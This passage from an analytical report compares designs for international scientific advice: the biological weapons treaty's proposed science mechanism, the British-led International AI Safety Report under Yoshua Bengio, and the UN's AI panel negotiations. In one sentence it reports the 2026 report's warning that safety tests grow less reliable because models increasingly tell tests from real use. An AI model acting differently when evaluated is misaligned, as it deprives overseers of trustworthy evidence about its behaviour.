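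The dispute does not seem to have disrupted the board's work, probably because the board does not accuse anyone. It is harder to tell whether Russia still trusts its advice. None of the 15 members of the AI group listed a Russian employer, but that could have other explanations. One obvious weakness is that the director-general appoints the board's members and also oversees the investigators Russia criticizes.

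### The biological treaty's long search for a panel

The Biological Weapons Convention has a small Implementation Support Unit at the UN but no inspectors or director-general. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. The convention's members hold a review conference every five years and a shorter meeting each year. They relied on meetings open to any member for scientific advice. The programme for 2018–2020, which United Nations (2019) reproduces, set aside two days a year to review science and technology.

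In December 2022 the members decided to develop a permanent mechanism for scientific advice and a second mechanism to support cooperation on peaceful biology. They asked a working group, open to every member, to recommend how both should operate. It had 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and could decide only by consensus.

Scientists tried out the idea much faster. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, for two days. As a mock advisory body for the treaty, they assessed how AI might affect biological security and called for continuous review of the subject. One state derailed the diplomats' own session that December on its final evening, according to the Council on Strategic Risks' *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (2025).

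### Open to all, or limited to a few?

Governments had two basic models. A body open to all members lets every country take part, including those with few biologists, so none can complain of being shut out. A small committee like the OPCW's board can examine a question in much more depth, but most countries will not have a national on it.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which its chair circulated in October 2025, combines a body open to experts from every member state with a smaller committee. Each state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then discuss the same topics over six days and write a report with findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions. Members of all these bodies would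 serve as individuals, work by consensus and record minority views.

The Review Group would be unwieldy because the treaty has nearly 190 members. UN meetings in Geneva usually run six hours a day, and if every state sent an expert, each would have about seven and a half minutes a year to speak. The committee would therefore do most of the scientific work.

The draft's criteria for choosing committee members follow the OPCW's almost word for word. But the biological treaty has no director-general to apply them, so the member states would jointly appoint the committee.

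| | OPCW's board | Biological weapons mechanism, October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | The treaty | A decision by member states |
| Who appoints the experts | The director-general | The review conference (committee); each state nominates one (Review Group) |
| Who sets the topics | The board and the director-general | The review conference sets broad themes; the annual meeting can assign topics within them |
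| Who can start a temporary group | The director-general, after consulting the board | All member states, if none objects |
| Who pays | The OPCW supplies staff; donors funded the AI group | Member states' required contributions, with voluntary extras |
| End date | None | The next review conference, unless it renews the mandate |

The draft's funding rules are better than the OPCW's in one respect, because required contributions would cover committee members' costs. Its rules on topics are worse, because although experts could propose topics, governments would fix the broad themes by consensus up to five years in advance. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommended flexible tasks and room for the experts to raise subjects themselves.

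Some delegates also wanted the experts to reach consensus on their reports, though many of them accepted that a report could set out opposing views. At an August 2026 meeting that the UN's disarmament research institute helped to organise, speakers with experience of scientific bodies likewise said that a clear record of dissent is legitimate and often more useful than forced agreement (UNIDIR, 2026).

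### Who objected

Richard Guthrie, who has followed these talks closely for many years, wrote in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that a few delegations were holding up progress in February 2026 and that most others supported the overall package. In August he named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their foreign policies were also becoming more closely aligned. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that their ministers had met a week earlier and promised to cooperate more in international forums, including this one.

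In February the United States wanted to delete any reference to fair representation by region and gender on the scientific bodies, and in August it was the only delegation that did not join a compromise on this wording. It also opposed letting donors other than member states, such as the EU, pay into the fund for peaceful uses of biology.

Many of the disputes were over sanctions, export controls, overseas military laboratories and whether verification had to be legally binding, which had little to do with scientific advice. But the scientific mechanism was part of the same package, and some delegates insisted that it and the cooperation mechanism have equal prominence. They reordered paragraphs so that the decisions on the two mechanisms would match.

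Delegates struggled with how to guarantee the independence of the mechanism's experts. Some wanted a government to be able to replace its expert if the expert left the committee. Many others wanted the mechanism's chair to choose the replacement, because experts whom governments could replace looked too much like government representatives. In August the delegates agreed on a compromise in which member states would choose the replacement at an informal meeting. They did not decide what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated the expert should share the blame.

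Guthrie noticed that many delegates had no experience of scientific advice. Before 2022, various organisations had spent considerable effort explaining it to diplomats, but most of those diplomats had since moved to other posts.

### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by pointing to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. He then asked delegates to confirm the paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks, but they reopened the first one and several more. They made better progress later in the week, agreeing, for example, that the Review Group would report every year.

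By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft at least informally, up from about 60% at the start of February. But every agreed paragraph lapses if they do not agree on the whole text, and Meyer had set aside some of the hardest questions, including the role of consensus in the new mechanisms and the powers of the annual meeting.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the working group's tenth session for 7–11 December 2026, the last five days of its mandate. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

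### What consensus does to a new body

Because decisions require consensus, the default takes effect when governments fail to agree. Under the October 2025 draft, the mechanism would end unless the next review conference renewed it, so a single government could close it by withholding consent. If the mechanism instead continued until a review conference decided to end it, a single government could keep it running. Delegates were divided over these options in February. When they returned to the renewal clause in August, Meyer pleaded with them to compromise. "No more my capital wants, my delegation wants," he said, according to a United Nations transcript.

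Governments that fear an unwelcome body also ask for more chances to block it. Under the October draft, a single objection would block a broad theme or a temporary group. If a new AI tool made it much easier to design a virus, any of nearly 190 governments could stop the biological mechanism from setting up a group on it, including a government that was using the tool for weapons. For a comparable chemical threat, the OPCW's director-general could set up a group after consulting the board.

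Delegates who want a fallback have a precedent from 2016, when the review conference failed to agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the next annual meeting, which succeeded. Some governments now want to give the annual meeting the power to take such decisions, while others insist on keeping them for the review conference, and they have to settle this disagreement by consensus too.

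Governments can sometimes create an advisory body even when they decide by consensus. The disarmament conference in Geneva also worked by consensus, yet it set up the group of seismologists within months. That group had a narrow task and did not depend on a second agreement. The founders of the OPCW's board put it in the treaty while governments were still negotiating everything else, so when the details came up in 1997, no government could use them to argue against having a board.

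Defenders of consensus argue that cooperation between states depends on it. They are partly right, because Russia could hardly reject the new entries in the chemical schedules after proposing some and accepting the rest. But consensus brings this benefit only when governments agree, and members of the biological treaty have gone four years without agreeing on scientific advice.

Some delegates have begun to talk privately about moving the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no provisions on peaceful cooperation, so a scientific body there would not need to be paired with one on cooperation. Governments could also decide by majority vote, as the UN General Assembly did when it appointed the members of its AI panel. Russia and Iran could then no longer block a biological weapons panel by themselves, but they could dismiss its reports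 much more easily.

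## The International AI Safety Report

Members of the biological weapons treaty have negotiated over a scientific panel for four years, but the governments behind the International AI Safety Report had a first version within six months, partly because they did not have to agree on the text. One scientist, Yoshua Bengio, decides the report's scope, authors and final wording. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and he now also co-chairs the UN's AI panel. The British government appointed him to lead the report and pays for much of the work.

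### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 30 nations present agreed to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, as Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, later told the chair of a parliamentary committee. Britain then commissioned Bengio to lead the report. Later summits gave the writers firm deadlines, and each edition came out in time for the next one.

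| Edition | Published | Experts | Who nominated the advisory panel | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | Paris, February 2025 |
| Second full report | February 2026 | more than 100 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | Delhi, February 2026 |

(The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy.) All three editions are syntheses.

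By the autumn of 2025, a yearly report looked too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they were publishing a short update on capabilities that October, nine months after the first full report. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) announced a second, on safeguards and risk management, in November.

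The second full report covers less ground than the first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restricted it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because they wanted to complement the work of the UN's new panel instead of repeating it. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, along with the chapters on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. Yet in an interview with Transformer at the launch (*Yoshua Bengio*), Bengio worried that the use of AI to create or preserve monopolies gets too little attention.

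### The chair's powers

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the interim and first full reports in only a few pages. The UK government said the UN climate panel's practice had helped inspire the rules, but they include nothing like the panel's line-by-line approval. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and makes the final decision on scope and wording. The report must stay neutral on policy and make no recommendations.

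Writers may also use high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves quickly. A similar rule might have helped the chemical weapons board handle Novichoks better.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each country at Bletchley could nominate one person. The panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair. When members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for a consensus, and if they cannot find one, he decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still object can record their view in a footnote or an appendix.

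The interim report has a one-page section headed "Differing views". Neither full report has such a section. Bengio may have satisfied the critics, or they may have settled for a footnote or given up.

Many of the nominees are not independent of their governments. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, lists a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce and the head of foreign relations at Türkiye's technology ministry, alongside professors of computer science and Sony's chief technology officer. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) calls the country's nominee, a research director at the national science agency, "Australia's representative". The ozone treaty's technology panel would exclude anyone who represents a government under the treaty, but officials do less harm on a panel that can only advise. They may even be useful,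 because the British government also asks members to promote the findings at home, which an official may find easier than a professor would.

### How companies comment

The 2024 rules do not mention companies, but in practice companies review a full draft at the same stage as the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers and civil society groups. The acknowledgements in the first full report list 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Those in the second list 18, including OpenAI for the first time. Zhipu.ai no longer appears, which leaves no Chinese developer.

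No writer listed an AI developer as an employer in the 2026 edition. By contrast, industry experts write much of the text in reports by the ozone treaty's technology panel. The AI report loses some inside knowledge as a result, but companies can still correct its mistakes during the review.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the companies' comments change the report, or whether a company softened a paragraph about its own model. The climate panel publishes every review comment with the authors' response, whereas this report's rules require only that the process be "open and publicly known", subject to government secrecy. Bengio and colleagues say that the writers consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate".

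The rules also call for openness about contributors' interests but do not cover recusal. The reports list each contributor's affiliation and note when someone changed jobs. Pascale Fung, for example, advised on the interim report before joining Meta, and Paul Christiano did so before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute.

### What Britain supplies

British ministers choose the chair. *International Resource* (2025), a contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes Bengio as a "direct Ministerial Appointment" and says the minister agreed to extend his term by 12 months for the second full report.

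Most of the money in the published contracts goes through Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. According to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the government paid Mila £200,000 for the first report. It paid £720,000 for the second, under a contract due to end on 31 March 2026. The government awarded both contracts without competition, arguing that only Mila could do the work. Mila uses the second contract to hire and pay writers, designers and proofreaders. The ministry argued that this would make the writers accountable to Bengio.

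Britain also supplies staff through its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), a government body that tests AI models and hosts the report's secretariat. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the institute and five at Mila. They organise the panel, collect its comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise Bengio on how to make the text suit policymakers. The Crown owns the report's copyright.

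Paying the writers through Mila protects them from the civil servants in London who might otherwise manage them. Bengio has written that it was important to him that Britain agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". But ministers can decline to renew his appointment or the contract. The chemical weapons board relies on the OPCW's director-general in a similar way, except that 193 governments oversee the OPCW, while only one government controls the budget for this report.

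### China stayed and the United States left

China has taken part in every edition. It nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the first two and made a nomination again in 2026. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing have been senior advisers throughout. Russia was not one of the 30 countries at Bletchley and has never had a nominee.

The United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce for the interim and first full reports. In July 2025, six months into President Trump's second term, its listed nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer from the same department. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries on the panel, the same ones as the previous year except for the United States.

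Bengio confirmed at the launch that the United States had declined to sign the final report, though it had commented on earlier drafts. The Department of Commerce gave no public explanation. A general retreat from such projects seems a more likely reason than a dispute over the findings, since Trump had ordered US withdrawal from the climate panel and dozens of other bodies a month earlier.

It is unclear what there was to sign, because the rules contain no step at which governments endorse the report, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. The November 2025 press release gave a different impression by describing the series as "backed by" more than 30 countries and international organisations. A government that disliked this claim had some reason to remove its name, even if it accepted the science.

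The American decision did little to weaken the report as research, since American academics still wrote much of it and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. But it made the report less useful in negotiations, because most of the leading developers are American and their government has not accepted this account of what their systems can do.

### What the writers found about capabilities

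The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, reported that experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, though none followed, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. The report was an honest summary of expert opinion at the time, but negotiators could have used it to justify almost any policy.

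The next edition was partly out of date before it appeared. Its writers finished on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI published early results from a new model, o3. In a note added to the front of *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. It had also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought was out of reach. He warned readers to keep this in mind when reading the rest of the report. But he had only the company's test scores, and he acknowledged that there was no public information about how o3 performed on real work.

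By February 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is a little more than a threefold increase, roughly in line with task length doubling every seven months. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), however, announced that AI systems could complete some software tasks that would take a person "multiple hours".

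Both statements can be true, because the length of task an agent can handle depends on how often it has to succeed. On the curve that METR fits to its test results, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is

t₈₀ = t₅₀ / 4^(1/b)

where t₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the 80% figure is a quarter of the 50% figure, so a model with a two-hour horizon could do only half-hour tasks at the stricter standard. If *b* is 0.5, the 80% figure is 16 times shorter. A diplomat who read only the press release would probably not have realised how much depended on the word "reliably".

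These figures aged quickly as well. The 12-hour time horizon that upset Cotra's forecast came only a month after the report.

The 2026 report's evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This shows that the companies were worried, but not how much the models would help. The report had to rely on what the companies chose to publish about tests of their own products. It also warned that such tests were becoming less reliable because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

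Bengio and colleagues presented more specific scenarios for the years to 2030 than before, drawing on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. They still considered it plausible that progress would slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

### The advantages of a chair with the last word

Bengio's note on o3 is the best evidence for organising a report this way. He was able to add an urgent finding in the few weeks between the end of writing and publication. If governments had already approved a summary line by line, as they do for the climate panel, he would have had to ask them to reopen it or leave the new results out.

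Bengio's authority also protects the kind of findings that delegations cut from the climate summary in Berlin. A government that objected to a passage about AI and cyberattacks could argue with him or add a dissenting note, but it could not delete the passage. The American case suggests that a government that still objects can do little except leave, and the American departure did not stop publication in 2026.

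Each edition opens with forewords in which a British minister and a minister of a country hosting a summit can express their own views. In the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued for fair access to computing power and data. At a climate approval session, a delegate might have tried to add the same point to the summary, where readers could not have told whose it was.

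The narrow subject also helps. The report covers only general-purpose AI, and since 2026 only the risks at its frontier, so a small team can keep up with the research and publish an update within months. But many governments care more about the subjects the report dropped. The 2026 edition estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Officials there may reasonably care more about the divide in AI research, which had its own chapter in 2025, than about what the newest American model can do.

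### One host, thirty guests

Britain's control of the money and staff would matter less if readers could see how the text changed between drafts. Nothing in the published record suggests that British officials altered a finding, but the staff who coordinate the edits work for a government with its own AI policy to defend, and the rules would not necessarily reveal interference. Publishing the review comments, as the climate panel does, would be an easy way to address this concern.

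The membership is a harder problem because it comes from the guest list for a British summit. More than 160 UN members have no nominee, and only three of the 29 countries on the 2026 panel, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in sub-Saharan Africa. Developing countries also felt left out of the early climate panel, but they had the right to join it. Under the British rules, panel membership should be "reevaluated" after each summit, but three summits later the only change in the list of countries was that the United States had left.

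The most serious weakness is the dependence on Bengio. He is one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, a fear that other leading researchers reject. He also directs research at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI, so he has a professional interest in whether people think current systems are dangerous. The report lists this affiliation, but a chair who has the final say on every sentence can hardly recuse himself.

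Bengio has chosen some colleagues who are likely to disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University was among the writers of both full reports, and his colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser on all three editions. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually. Their participation makes it less likely that the report's hundred or so contributors are just endorsing Bengio's opinion. But the rules ask for a breadth of views and let the chair decide what counts as enough, so including critics depends on Bengio's goodwill, and a future chair could choose a team more likely to agree.

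### Bengio's second post

The UN panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The UN report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, while the International AI Safety Report now covers mainly frontier risks. In 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford had proposed dividing the work between bodies.

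Having Bengio in both posts makes it easier to avoid duplication, because he knows what each team is working on. The two reports are also less likely to confuse governments by using different definitions. But governments lose an independent check. If two groups with different leaders conclude that AI is improving quickly, a sceptical delegate has more reason to believe it than if the same scientist led both. A delegate who distrusts Bengio may dismiss both reports. The risk is smaller at the UN, where he shares the chair and cannot decide the text alone.

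He has tried to keep his roles as researcher and chair apart. In the February interview with Transformer, he said, speaking as a researcher, that it was in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI. Headlines can easily omit that distinction, and negotiators may be uneasy that the person summarising the evidence for them also has a view on what they should agree to.

### An uncertain third edition

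The International AI Safety Report has appeared regularly, but Britain has commissioned it one edition at a time, and it does not yet have a standing body like the climate panel behind it. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they find "a suitable long-term international home", but did not say where that might be or how they would choose it.

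By early December 2026, neither Britain nor Bengio appeared to have announced a third full report, a new contract with Mila or a permanent host. The first two full reports came out about a year apart, so a third on the same schedule would be due in early 2027. The ministry published the contract notice for the second report more than nine months before the launch.

The UN is the obvious candidate to host the report permanently, since nearly every country belongs to it and its own AI panel already reports every year. The report would then no longer depend on a single host country or on which countries that host invites. But member states would have to agree on the rules, and they might not give another chair the powers that Britain gave Bengio.

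## How states negotiated the UN's scientific panel on AI

Yoshua Bengio has final authority over the International AI Safety Report because one government appointed him and pays for the work. The UN's panel had to be acceptable to 193 governments, and in 2025 their diplomats spent eight months arguing over how much control to keep. They had already agreed to create a panel, but on little else. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that called for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments, companies and campaigners would discuss AI policy.

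### Two designs from researchers

A month before the compact, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that no single body could assess AI for the whole world. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, held with Oxford University that July. They reasoned that a report covering every country's concerns takes longer to write and gives governments more to fight over, while one limited to advanced AI would frustrate governments that worry more about missing the benefits. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but rules out the newest data, which companies hold. Scientists who work without governments can avoid political pressure, but governments may feel free to ignore them.

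The paper therefore proposed two reports. At the UN, scientists and governments would together produce a broad report every few years, much as the climate panel does. Outside the UN, independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, succeeding the British-led one. The paper considered three hosts for the yearly report, each with a weakness. The OECD had the most experience, but its members were mostly rich countries. The International Science Council depended on project funding. The network of government AI safety institutes was small and did not include China.

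The UN already had a model that gave governments less control: its committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. They warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support.

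A drawback of their plan is that it would put the fastest-moving subject, what the newest models can do, in the report that governments had the least reason to accept. A delegate who disliked an estimate could point out that no government had approved it, then wait years for the UN's version.

Robert Trager, who had worked on that paper, co-wrote a different plan the following spring. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) called for a body that would both involve governments and work quickly. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people with no direct ties to government or industry would write a yearly report, drawing on four working groups of 15 to 20 outside specialists each. One group would cover capabilities and risks and could suggest thresholds for judging them. Each group could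 include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society, to keep the panel's information current.

Under the proposal by Morse and colleagues, a council of 40 states could have changed the experts' wording by a two-thirds vote, and any member could have added a footnote of dissent. If all 40 voted, changing a sentence would have taken 27 votes, whereas a single determined delegation may be able to get a sentence deleted from a climate summary. Morse and colleagues modelled the council on the governing boards of the UN agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have 36 and 35 member states. They preferred voting to consensus because a yearly report leaves little time to win over holdouts.

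The plan protected individual sentences better than it protected the whole report. The council also had to approve the finished text by a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could have blocked it until the experts reworded a passage. Gathering 14 votes is much harder than finding one, but it is not very hard in an organisation where countries often vote in blocs.

### A plenary or no link at all

The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, ran the talks, which opened on 17 January 2025. The clearest early demands came from the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together with China. In February, its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) asked for a structure like the climate panel's. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect the panel's leaders, and independent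 scientists would staff the working groups. The group also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries.

Richer states opposed any way for governments to influence the experts. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries before joining an American think tank, describes the link those countries wanted as "tenuous", a way for governments to give administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. In its early statements, the group sought a stronger link than that, and Oweke's description better fits the position it later retreated to. The group did not initially ask for line-by-line approval, but the climate panel's plenary has that power, and a plenary on AI could have claimed it later.

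Both sides could cite the climate panel's history. In Berlin in 2014, governments had used their power to delete accurate findings, and richer states feared they would do the same with AI. But scientists from developing countries had been scarce in the panel's early years, and most developing countries had no nominee on the British-led AI report. Self-interest probably played a part too, because rich countries and China employ most leading AI researchers, and a panel chosen on expertise alone would have been mostly their nationals.

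The two sides agreed more easily on keeping technology companies and the UN's own agencies at a distance. According to Oweke, several UN agencies work on AI and compete for mandates and shrinking donor money. Some lobby governments to adopt negotiating positions that would strengthen their own agency and weaken another. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to handle the panel's logistics and stay out of its decisions.

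### Five drafts in four months

On 28 February, the two ambassadors began with a list of ideas, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper suggested regular assessments of AI's capabilities, early warnings about fast-moving technologies, and a committee to select the experts. In March the G77 rejected the selection committee because it wanted governments to elect the panel's leaders. It also asked that all member states be able to see how the panel was funded.

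The first full text, or "zero draft", followed on 19 March and proposed two committees in an attempt to satisfy both sides. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the panel and write its reports. The General Assembly would elect 40 advisers, divided equally among the UN's regional groups, to "contribute" to the reports. Members of both committees would serve in a personal capacity.

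Business groups and campaigners responded very differently to this draft. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) welcomed the small expert committee and asked for company scientists to be able to serve on it. It also wanted the text to rule out new research. *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter from the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, six other groups and three researchers, warned that the elected advisers might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. The draft would not have prevented this, because it did not define what contributing meant.

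Diplomats went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the schedule on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The revision of 15 May merged the two committees into one panel of 40 and came closest to what the developing countries wanted. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups, describes a proposed General Assembly Plenary on AI. The Plenary would meet twice a year, hear from the panel and give it input. It would also elect half of a 20-member committee that would appoint the scientists, and the Secretary-General would choose the other half.

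The proposed plenary stayed in the draft resolution for less than three weeks. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) records that the next draft, dated 4 June, dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would propose 40 names and the Assembly would appoint them. This draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, was also weaker on conflicts of interest, because it only encouraged candidates to disclose them.

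The G77 and China would not support the proposal. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the British campaign group Global Partners Digital, criticised it from the other direction, calling the new appointment process "more state-centric" because outsiders no longer had a formal part in choosing the members. Given these objections, the ambassadors issued a compromise draft on 24 June, most of which survived into the final resolution.

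| | Zero draft, 19 March | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Assembly appoints 40 from a "closed list" by the Secretary-General | Assembly appoints 40 from a list by the Secretary-General | Same as June 24 |
| Nominations to be considered | From governments and others | From governments and others | From governments and others | Only governments' nominations mentioned |
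| Conflicts of interest | Candidates must disclose them | Candidates and members encouraged to disclose them | Candidates and members must disclose them | Same as June 24 |
| Updates to the General Assembly | None required | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |
| Voluntary contributions | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged, and made public | Encouraged, and made public |
| Review in 2027–28 | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |

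On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. The deadline was one o'clock the next afternoon. The text that the Assembly adopted in August differs from this revision, so at least one government presumably objected.

The differences between the versions suggest that the objections were about how many members could come from one country and who could nominate them. The June draft allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. The United Nations text of 17 July replaced this with a limit of two from the same employer or institution, so one country could have taken a large share of the seats. It also dropped the reference to governments' nominations. The final version contains both limits and restores the reference to governments, but leaves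 out nominations from anyone else.

The developing countries gave up the plenary and the elected leadership, and won smaller concessions in return. Contributions to the panel would be public, governments' nominations would receive "due consideration", and members would report to the Assembly up to twice a year. The mandatory review, which the G77 had opposed, became optional. Richer states got a panel whose text no government can edit. In its statement at the adoption, the G77 stressed its flexibility but said this did not mean it was willing to compromise on its core priorities, above all helping developing countries build their own AI expertise.

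The zero draft covered AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts", but from May onwards the drafts left out capabilities. The early warnings in the February paper disappeared as well. The panel can hardly judge risks without judging what AI systems can do, and its first report discusses capabilities at length. But a government that dislikes a forecast of what AI systems will soon be able to do could argue that the panel has exceeded its mandate.

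### The rules as adopted

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. It created a panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The Secretary-General would have picked the co-chairs under the zero draft, so letting the members elect them gave the panel some independence from the UN's leadership.

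The panel may only synthesise and analyse existing research. The ICC had asked for this limit, whereas the G77 had wanted the panel to commission studies. The panel can point out that a subject has received little study, but it cannot pay anyone to study it. Its members' independence therefore does not extend to the evidence they use. Oweke notes that industry funds much AI research and that this favours commercial applications over research on AI's effects on society.

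The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which it presents at the Global Dialogue, and can add short papers on particular themes. The co-chairs also update the General Assembly on the panel's progress at meetings where governments give their views. The resolution gives governments no power to approve or amend what the panel writes.

All candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution excludes only UN system employees outright. Government officials and company employees can serve, although Morse and colleagues would have excluded both from their main committee. The ban on UN staff alone seems odd because technology companies have much more to gain from a favourable report than most UN agencies do, but Oweke's account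 of agencies competing for influence over AI makes it easier to understand.

The resolution provides no new money. The Secretary-General must support the panel "within existing resources", and the rest has to come from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations or companies. An AI developer could therefore help pay for the body that assesses its products, as long as the contribution is public. No rule limits how much one donor can give or prohibits earmarking.

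When it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that starts in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether the panel continues. The panel is in a safer position than the proposed biological weapons mechanism, which would end unless a conference renewed it by consensus. The resolution sets no end date for the AI panel, so it presumably continues if the Assembly does nothing. The Assembly can also decide by vote, so one government cannot block the decision.

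### A dialogue without a treaty

Governments could more easily give up control of the panel's reports because they were not negotiating a treaty based on them. Under the May draft, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue would have held informal consultations before each meeting in New York on a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt. The declaration became a resolution in June and a declaration again in July. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, so any negotiations on binding limits on AI will have to take place elsewhere.

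In Berlin, governments cut text that could have affected what each country had to do under the coming Paris Agreement. No finding in the AI panel's report has such immediate consequences for a government, so the panel's freedom is less of an achievement than it looks. If later findings do, states that accepted an independent panel in 2025 may want a plenary after all, and they could ask for one at the coming review.

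### Why military AI is off limits

The exclusion of military AI also became firmer from draft to draft. The June 4 text only mentioned in passing that the Global Digital Compact applied to "the non-military domain". The third revision added that the resolution itself did not address the development or use of AI for military purposes. In July the ambassadors extended this exclusion to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final resolution kept that wording.

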